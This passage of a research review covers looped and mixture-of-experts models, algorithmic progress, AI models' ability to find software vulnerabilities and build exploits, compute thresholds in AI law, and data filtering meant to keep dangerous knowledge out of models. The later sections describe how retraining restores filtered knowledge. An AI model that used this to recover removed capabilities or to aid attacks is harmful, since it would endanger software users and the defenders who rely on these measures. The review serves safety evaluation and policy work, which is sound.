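This formula implies that more passes would keep adding effective parameters forever. Chen and colleagues at Meta found instead that the gains level off. They fitted three scaling laws to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at 16. A law that treated every pass as worth a full set of new layers, which is the assumption in *Parcae* (2026), had a typical error of 0.257. The error was 0.031 for the formula that Schwethelm and colleagues use, and 0.009 for a formula with a ceiling:

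effective parameters = N + κ1 × N_loop × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/κ2))

N is the model's parameter count, N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated layers, and R is the number of passes. The fitted constant κ1 sets the ceiling, and κ2 sets how quickly the model approaches it. More experts raised the ceiling, probably because the router can send a token to different experts on each pass. *Parcae* acknowledges that its evidence comes only from small models.

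Chen and colleagues also trained a looped mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one about twice its size, using the same amount of compute for each.

| Test | Ordinary, 0.6B active of 2.9B | Looped four times, 0.3B active of 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 tests | 50.2 | 46.7 |

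The looped model matched the larger one on reasoning but fell far behind on facts. Some of the gap may come from training data, since the looped model was trained on about 3 trillion tokens and the larger one on about 6 trillion. But its smaller size is also a plausible cause, because Zhu and colleagues report that looped and ordinary models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They say looping helps a model combine facts it has already stored.

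The evidence that looped models are better at reasoning is less settled. Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on maths problems or simple reasoning tasks. They used far less compute than the other two groups, so their models may have been too weak to show a difference. Looping can also make training unstable. Zhu and colleagues began with eight passes and had to reduce them to four after sudden jumps in the loss.

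### Ensembles when text is scarce

An ensemble is a group of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged. In *Pre-Training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of small models can beat one large model when a developer has plenty of compute but little text. They note that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year, while web text grows only about 3%.

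Every model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, making a single model larger soon stopped helping because it began to overfit. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each update, worked best at up to 30 times its usual strength. With this change, larger models did better again, and the fitted curve approached a loss of 3.43 as the parameter count went to infinity.

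An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each, or 900 million in total, had a lower loss than the curve predicts for a single model of any size. The loss curve for larger and larger ensembles of these models approached 3.34. Kim and colleagues cite a theory that a single model tends to learn one of several features that could each predict the answer, while separately trained models learn different ones.

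Kim and colleagues estimated that loss would fall towards 3.17 as both the size of the models and the number in the ensemble grew without limit. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach that loss. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. Ensembling accounts for only part of this gain, since a single 1.4B model with the stronger weight decay already did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much.

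Five such models have 7 billion parameters in total, so the ensemble does not save on parameters during training. But it can then be used to train a small model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300M models generate text, then trained a new 300M model on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single 300M model, and its loss of 3.36 was also below the 3.43 limit. Text from a single 300M model could also improve a new model of the same size, so the method does not require training a larger model. The main tests used very little text. The gains persisted up to 1.6 billion tokens, but any claim about larger datasets is an extrapolation.

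### Would these designs help with rare tasks?

Huang and colleagues varied only the width of dense models, so they did not test whether other architectures protect rare tasks from interference. The studies of mixture-of-experts models, Engram, looping and ensembles mainly report average loss and general benchmarks, so they don't answer the question either. But how each design works gives some idea of whether it would help with rare tasks.

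In a mixture-of-experts model, a token updates an expert's parameters only if the router sends the token to that expert. If the router picks six of 72 experts for each token, each expert processes about 8% of the tokens on average. If a rare task's examples went to an expert that handled little else, updates for common tasks would seldom undo what that expert had learned. But the router has to learn this division from the same training data, in which the rare task hardly affects the loss. Every token also updates the attention layers and any shared experts. The extra capacity is a more dependable benefit. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold frequency for facts falls as capacity grows, and experts add capacity with little extra computation.

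Engram separates rare material more directly, because the text determines which rows change. If a drug's name appears once in a billion tokens, its rows change only when the model trains on that name or on sequences that share those rows. Cheng and colleagues also exempted the table from weight decay, so rows that go unused for a long time should barely fade. Collisions weaken this protection. A vocabulary of about 99,000 merged tokens allows almost 10 billion pairs, and the largest table in their size tests had 10 million slots. A rare sequence may therefore share some of its rows with common ones, which update them far more often.

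The lookup also works only for short, exact sequences. In Huang and colleagues' comparison task, Engram could store the answer for each pair of tokens it had seen, but a stored answer for "address analyze" would not help with pairs it had not seen. To answer those, the rest of the network would still have to learn the order of the tokens.

PopQA is the test in Cheng and colleagues' paper that comes closest to measuring knowledge of rare facts. Replacing 17 experts with a lookup table raised the score only from 19.2% to 19.4%. Enlarging the table by 12.8 billion parameters raised the score by another 1.8 points. The extra storage seems to have helped more than the change in how the model stored its knowledge. However, these scores are averages, so the change on the rarest facts could have been larger.

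Looping gives a model no extra parameters in which to store a rare task. It might still help indirectly, because Schwethelm and colleagues found that the best looped model for a given amount of compute is wider than the best ordinary one, though it has fewer parameters. In Huang and colleagues' simplified network, width determines how many features the model can keep. If the same is true of language models, the looped model might learn more of the rare tasks than the ordinary one, but if the total number of parameters matters more, it would learn fewer of them.

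An ensemble is unlikely to learn a task that is well below the threshold frequency for its members. Each member trains on the same mixture and faces the same competition between tasks, and averaging cannot recover an ability that none of them has. Near the threshold, chance differences might lead some models to learn the task and others not to. Kim and colleagues' results provide little evidence about this, because most of the models in their main tests had more parameters than training tokens and so were much less likely to run short of capacity than Huang and colleagues' small models.

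### Gains that grow with compute

The largest architectural improvement in language models so far did not make scale less useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimated how much changes between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. They also removed newer components from transformers to measure each one's contribution.

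The part of a transformer's loss above the minimum possible loss fell as compute to the power −0.093, and the same part of an LSTM's loss fell as compute to the power −0.067. These exponents imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its compute advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. The transformer needed about 1/8 as much compute as the LSTM to reach the same loss at the easiest target the researchers tested, and about 1/77 as much at the scale of 2017 models.

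At the compute used for notable models in 2023, the extrapolated total gain was a factor of 3,360. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes a doubling from mixture of experts, which the researchers assumed based on other studies and did not test themselves.

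The better balance between size and data made models smaller by changing how developers allocate compute, without a new architecture. A 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into parameters. For 1.3 × 10^22 operations of training compute, Gundlach and colleagues' formulas for that advice give a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. Their formulas for the later Chinchilla advice give about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. The difference matters more as compute increases.

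These totals are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger than the compute such a model needs. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction moves the total gain from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860, even when the curves still match the measurements at small scale. But the two changes still accounted for most of the gain in all of these variations.

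The newer components of the transformer had much smaller effects, and the effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from four of them gives a factor of 3.55, but the four together gave only 1.33. Developers therefore can't assume that the gains from experts, lookup tables and looping will multiply. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post that relies heavily on this research, guesses that changes to architecture and training methods since 2018 have reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, not counting the transformer itself and its proper tuning. Its author has no experience of training language models. The post also notes that some important advances, such as handling much longer inputs, are hard to express as savings in compute.

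The transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute, so the apparent rate of progress depends on which architecture is the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs. The same series stays about twice as efficient as dense transformers, so it shows no progress against that baseline.

A developer with a small budget gains much less from such advances. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 operations, compared with thousands at the scale of 2023 models. This makes new architectures hard to judge from small experiments, since a design that would be valuable in a very large model may look only slightly better, or even worse, in a small one.

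## Do dangerous capabilities still depend on the largest models?

Most of the experiments described so far tested harmless abilities, such as recalling birth dates or solving maths problems. Finding flaws in software is one of the better documented abilities that could do serious harm. Defenders look for these flaws, called vulnerabilities, to repair them. An attacker also needs an exploit, a working way to use a vulnerability to do something the software should prevent, such as taking control of a computer. A model can be good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits.

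### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations, which could use it to repair important software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested it. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In the same test, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

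Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, since a model that is better at understanding and repairing code should also be better at seeing how code can fail. But their explanation doesn't show that a larger network caused these improvements. Anthropic has not published the model's parameter count or training compute, and better programming data or more reinforcement learning could also have made it a better programmer.

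In a simple search procedure, the model first rated each file in a program from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. Separate copies of the model then examined different files, running the program to test for possible vulnerabilities, and a final copy checked each report. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

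Few people outside Anthropic have checked the results. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that by 22 May the company had collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities from 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 91%. Anthropic's policy was to send the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the rate may differ for the rest.

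### What cheaper models found in isolated code

Fort argues in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the system around a model matters more than the model itself. He works at AISLE, whose rival system uses models from several developers to find and repair vulnerabilities, so the company benefits if customers agree. Anthropic had showcased a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. Fort isolated the function containing this flaw, gave it to eight cheaper models with some background on what the code did, and asked each for a security assessment. All eight spotted the flaw. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, has only 3.6 billion active parameters and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

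Several of the eight models need little compute to run but are not small. DeepSeek R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token but has 671 billion in total, and Kimi K2 has about a trillion in total. Because a mixture of experts can store almost as much as a dense model of the same total size, these results are weak evidence of what a small model can do. Better evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters in total, and from two dense models with 31 and 32 billion.

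The smaller models did much worse on the OpenBSD flaw. The FreeBSD flaw was a straightforward case of a common programming mistake, while the OpenBSD flaw depended on an unusual combination of conditions. Only GPT-OSS-120b, which has 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the whole problem, and Kimi K2 came close. GPT-OSS-20b missed it, and Qwen3 32B declared the code robust. This looks like the difference between common and rare tasks, but size alone doesn't explain the results, because DeepSeek R1 failed with more than five times as many parameters as GPT-OSS-120b. Each model had only one attempt.

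After Fort published the results, a reader gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested six models three times on each version. They found the flaw every time in the original, but 12 of the 18 answers about the repaired code also reported one. Five of the six models made this mistake at least once, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 made it every time. For those three, the original result is weak evidence of skill, since a model that called all code faulty would have passed the same test.

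False alarms become a serious problem in a large program, where nearly all the code is sound. If 10 of 10,000 functions contain a vulnerability, a model that finds all 10 but also flags 5% of the others will produce about 510 reports, of which about 2% are correct. Someone has to check them all, unless the system can test automatically whether a reported flaw is real.

### Searching without knowing where to look

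Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, objected that isolating the faulty function and describing the problem removes most of the work. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a harder test on the same two flaws. The company asked three leading closed models and two Chinese ones, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, to find a vulnerability in the whole file. Each model had eight attempts at each flaw. Only three of the 80 runs produced an answer that named the right flaw as the main finding and explained at least part of how it worked.

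The models did better when they were shown only the faulty function. The closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 of their runs. A model identified all three parts of the OpenBSD flaw in only four of the 40 runs, and in one of those four it then concluded that the code was safe.

Semgrep did not run Mythos Preview under the same conditions, so the test can't show how much better it would have done. Eight attempts are also too few to rule out an occasional success. A model that finds a flaw in one attempt out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Vidoc Security got better results with its own workflow from two of the same closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Both reproduced the FreeBSD finding, and Opus 4.6 also reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file scanned.

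Information about the target can matter as much as the choice of model. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, tests whether models can trigger known flaws in real programs. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the success rate of one older model, GPT-4.1, rose from 3.45% to 17.12% as the researchers gave it more information about each flaw. The system around a model can supply some of this information by narrowing the search. Cloudflare found that pointing a general coding agent at a large body of code gave poor coverage, partly because such agents pursue one idea at a time. However, its engineers also found that Mythos Preview's reports took less work to assess than those of other models.

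The best models' advantage at finding flaws also depends on the kind of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* covers one common fault in websites, a failure to check whether a user is allowed to see a particular record. Mythos Preview came 15th out of 17 for the share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, beat it for $4.29 a run. But Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and had it look for many other kinds of flaw too. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini made a more controlled comparison in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, testing eight models in turn in their company's otherwise unchanged system. The best closed models still led by a narrow margin at finding 15 known flaws in a small web application.

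Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage at finding vulnerabilities is unclear. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Those tools had already searched the same code, though, so little may have been left to find.

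### From a flaw to a working attack

The case for needing a frontier model, one of the most capable available, is stronger for developing exploits. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test this skill, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Anthropic's researchers were most worried by the model's ability to combine separate steps into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, 2026).

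Fort describes a similar limit. The cheaper models could discuss whether the FreeBSD flaw was exploitable and which general approach to use, but none proposed the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a practical obstacle. Some suggested alternatives, but Fort did not test them or give the models tools to do so.

Being able to build exploits also makes a model better at finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI cites this as one reason Mythos Preview raised few false alarms. A good system can do some of the same checking with ordinary software. Anthropic, for example, used a program that detects memory errors to confirm all 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model had reported.

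Average scores can make weaker models seem closer to a complete attack than they are. ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in a browser component and gives credit for partial progress. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, scored 32.2% in tests by its competitor Z.ai. But when the US and UK AI safety institutes evaluated it in July, it did not achieve the most severe outcome on any task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. The best closed models, with their safeguards turned off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

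Open-weight models have since produced some complete exploits. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period between a developer publishing the code for a patch and users receiving the update. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox patches into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. As in AISLE's test, the model did not have to find the flaw itself, because a published patch shows where it was.

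Long attacks are harder still. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The result doesn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The network also had no defenders. AISI had earlier found that Mythos Preview improved on previous models, including in multi-stage attacks like this one.

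### How far open-weight models trail

Once an open-weight model matches a closed one, anyone can run a comparable model without the developer's safeguards. Defenders have until then to prepare. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

| Measurement | Open-weight models' lag |
|---|---|
| AISI, 70 separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on networks | just under 7 months |
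| Lyptus Research, tasks timed with human experts | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, general capabilities | 4 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. Its researchers consider the result on simulated attacks less reliable because it comes from fewer tests. They also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the real gap may be slightly smaller than measured. At listed prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model made less progress.

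The figures from Epoch AI and AISI are not quite comparable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the best open-weight model available in October 2026 with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that this open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). AISI compares release dates. By that method, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, would be four to five months behind. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

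Open-weight developers have lagged by an average of four months in general capabilities since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. They may therefore be slightly further behind in cybersecurity than in general capabilities.

The lag shows how quickly an ability spreads from a few closed models to other very large ones, such as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters and was developed by a large company. None of these measurements shows how small a model with that ability can be. The lag may also depend on the closed models themselves. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a security firm's suspicion that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from two American models. Z.ai did not comment on the claim.

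### A large gain with no added parameters

GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a hacking skill that improved without a larger model. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's release description, the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training after pretraining.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
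| ExploitBench (progress towards an exploit) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploits built in two hours) | 29 | 105 | 181 |

The model caught up with the best closed models at triggering known flaws but stayed well behind them at building exploits. Z.ai chose the tests and measured the results itself.

Accounts differ on whether Z.ai set out to improve this skill. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company deliberately added data and practice environments that rewarded the model for finding flaws, but did not expect the model to get so much better at building exploits. KrASIA reports that Z.ai did not train the model specifically for cybersecurity, and that the skill appeared as the company expanded reinforcement learning in realistic software projects. In both accounts, training aimed at one ability also improved a related, more dangerous one. Both models had the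 same large base, so the comparison can't show whether the same training would have worked on a small one.

### What capability forecasts can miss

A forecast based on parameters or pretraining compute would have predicted no difference between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Forecasters can allow for average efficiency gains, but they can't tell from an average across many abilities that one company has built thousands of practice tasks for a particular skill. They would need to know what developers are training their models to do, which developers often keep secret.

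A model's capabilities also depend on how much computation it uses after training. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, the length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the measured rate of progress, new models would take about ten months to make the same gain. A developer who tests a model with a small token budget may therefore badly underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

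Tests on weaker models can fail in the opposite way, by showing no sign of an ability that stronger models have. Opus 4.6 produced two Firefox exploits and Mythos Preview produced 181, an increase that developers probably wouldn't have predicted by extrapolating from the first result. Small trial models can mislead developers in the same way, although the Firefox result doesn't show that size caused the difference.

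Some of the jump may come from all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady progress on the separate steps of an exploit look sudden. Measuring the steps separately would give earlier warning. Anthropic did something similar when it graded crashes in open-source programs on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control of the program. Opus 4.6 caused over 250 crashes at the two lowest levels and one at level 3, while Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs. The earlier model's scores showed partial progress toward full control, but nobody could have predicted from them how soon the next model would reach it.

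A general cybersecurity score may also be a poor guide to how well a model handles unusual software. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that language models do best on code like that in their training data, such as popular browsers and web frameworks, and should do worst on medical devices, industrial control systems and old banking software. (Bruce Schneier, who runs the site, reportedly advises AISLE.) The argument is based on how models learn rather than on measurements, but it fits the evidence on rare tasks. If it is right, an attacker with access to code for these unusual systems could train an open-weight model on it, and public benchmarks would not show the improvement.

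### Rules based on training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model can do.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing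 catastrophic risks. A similar New York law is due to take effect in January 2027. A US federal reporting rule with a threshold of 10^26 operations ended when President Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025.

Mixture-of-experts models can be very large and still fall below these thresholds. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion parameters for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its pretraining would reach 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 420 trillion. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. GPT-OSS-120b, which worked out the OpenBSD flaw, would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold, more than the 240 trillion in the Common Crawl collection that Mohri and colleagues studied. Post-training adds more operations, and Z.ai has not disclosed how many it used for GLM-5.3.

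If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a model trained a year from now with 10^25 operations will match a current 10^26 model. At twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, this would take a little over three years. A fixed compute threshold would still cover the newest frontier models, but a growing number of models with the same dangerous abilities would fall below it.

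Thresholds also miss some of the capability added after the main training run. The AI Act counts the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. Fine-tuning an open-weight model for hacking could take far less than that. The surrounding system and the number of tokens a user pays for don't count toward the threshold, although both made a large difference in the tests above. Hooker, whose 2024 paper opposes fixed thresholds, recommends adjusting them as models change and combining compute with other measures of risk.

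The argument for keeping a threshold is that compute remains a good guide to where new abilities will appear first. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The largest training run that Mohri and colleagues cite used about 5 × 10^26 operations, well above both thresholds in force, and few companies can afford anything similar. A regulator can therefore use compute to pick out a small number of models for close testing without guessing which dangerous skill they will gain. This is valuable when the developer says it did not train for the skill, as with Mythos Preview.

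Lowering the threshold enough to cover smaller models such as GPT-OSS-20b would also cover a great many harmless ones. If OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20b on 15 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken about 3 × 10^23 operations, a thirtieth of the European threshold. It makes more sense to use compute as a first filter and add a second test based on what a model can do. The AI Act already allows this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

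For open-weight models, the second test has to come before release, because nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks for security checks, after its own benchmarks showed how much the model had improved. It did so by choice, and a compute threshold might not have required any testing.

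## Can the choice of training data keep dangerous abilities out and safe behaviour in?

Showing a model a task more often can help it learn the task, so showing it the task rarely enough should stop it from learning. Developers use this idea to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models, removing text on subjects such as biological weapons from the data before training begins. These safety filters have a different aim from quality filters, which remove text a model would learn little from. Developers also add text about how an AI system should behave in situations that ordinary training data seldom covers.

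### Removing a subject token by token

Safety filters are expensive and risky to test directly, because only a large model could give useful help with a real weapon. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, trying to produce models that knew little medicine but still knew biology, the subject closest to it.

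Most filters remove whole documents. Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, because a few sentences about medicine can appear in a page about something else, such as a news report on a war. To find the medical tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They gave the same label to neighbouring tokens that activated one of these features. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. They trained the language model on text with a blank marker in place of each medical token.

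They measured the effect as a compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8B model, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with token filtering and about 30-fold with document filtering. At 20 training tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so a 7,000-fold slowdown means that the 1.8B model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters. The study had no models that small, so the exact figure depends on extending a trend line.

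The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, though token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Some of their free-form answers to health questions were fluent but completely false, and others were nonsense. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

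A model trained without data on a dangerous subject might fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training filtered and unfiltered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that a token-filtered model only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. That would let it refuse a whole subject but not treat two filtered subjects differently, and the filtered models did have trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

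### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it on the missing subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well filtering survives this. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, and filtered out text related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen". It kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the data.
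2. A classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those it judged to contain relevant knowledge.

The stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the list flagged, about 8% of the main training data. Running the full filter took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on a public set of questions about harmless biology that could be relevant to weapons. Always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they showed no loss of general ability.

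The researchers then trained the models for 10,000 updates on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as unfiltered models with safeguards added after their original training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text also broke those safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

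Filtering looks much weaker in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a follow-up to the medical experiments. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested suppression, in which one update after every 50 ordinary ones trains the model to be worse at predicting medical text.

| Method | Tokens needed, 113M model | Tokens needed, 1.03B model |
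|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering plus suppression | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Part of the increase for token filtering probably comes from the largest model's stricter filter, which removed 20% of the tokens instead of 15%.

A hundred thousand tokens is less text than a novel and far too little to teach a model medicine. The unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so the filtered one could probably catch up on this measure partly by picking up the style of medical papers. Style would help less in the test that Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) ran in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They removed biology from a 254M-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on the missing articles. It needed 85 million tokens to match a model that had seen those articles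 from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, and style alone would not help with that. Because the studies measured different things, they don't give a single figure for how long the effect of filtering lasts.

Training on even 300 million tokens would not take much computing power. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get. Their retraining dataset and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

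### Do larger models learn from what a filter misses?

Larger models can learn tasks from rarer examples, so they should also learn more from dangerous text that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues give this as a reason to seek methods beyond filtering. Mohri and colleagues found that large models can benefit even from pages that quality filters discard. But Rathi and Radford found that filtering was more effective for their larger models.

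The two findings are compatible because the compute slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one. Suppose that the avoidable loss on medical text falls as C^−a without filtering and as C^−b with it, where C is training compute and b is smaller than a. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered one trained with compute proportional to C^(b/a), so

slowdown ∝ C^(1 − b/a)

If b is half of a, a hundredfold increase in compute makes the slowdown ten times larger. Rathi and Radford did find a smaller exponent for the filtered models, which means they fell further behind unfiltered models as both grew. But a filtered model's loss on medical text also falls as compute grows, so the result does not show that larger filtered models knew less medicine than smaller ones. A model's danger depends more on what it can do than on how far it trails another model. The exam scores are better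 evidence of what the models could do, and they show that even the largest filtered model had learned little that it could use.

A larger model might still cross the threshold. Gu and colleagues found that the frequency a model needs to learn a fact falls as its size to the power 1.152. If that applied here, a model could make up for a filter by being larger:

| Share of the relevant text that the filter misses | Increase in size that would make up for the filter |
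|---|---|
| 10% | 7 times |
| 2% | 30 times |
| 1% | 55 times |
| 0.1% | 400 times |

If a filter missed 1% of the text it was meant to remove, a model with about 100 billion parameters would learn the same facts as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. This estimate is rough because its exponent comes from invented biographies. It also assumes that both models train on the same amount of text. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so a larger model would train on more of what the filter missed.

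Retraining experiments give this concern some support. The larger of Glarou and Jaggi's two models in the table above had trained on about nine times as much text as the smaller one, but after document filtering it needed slightly fewer medical tokens to catch up. As a share of pretraining, that was about 0.006% for the smaller model and 0.0005% for the larger. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed proportionally less retraining.

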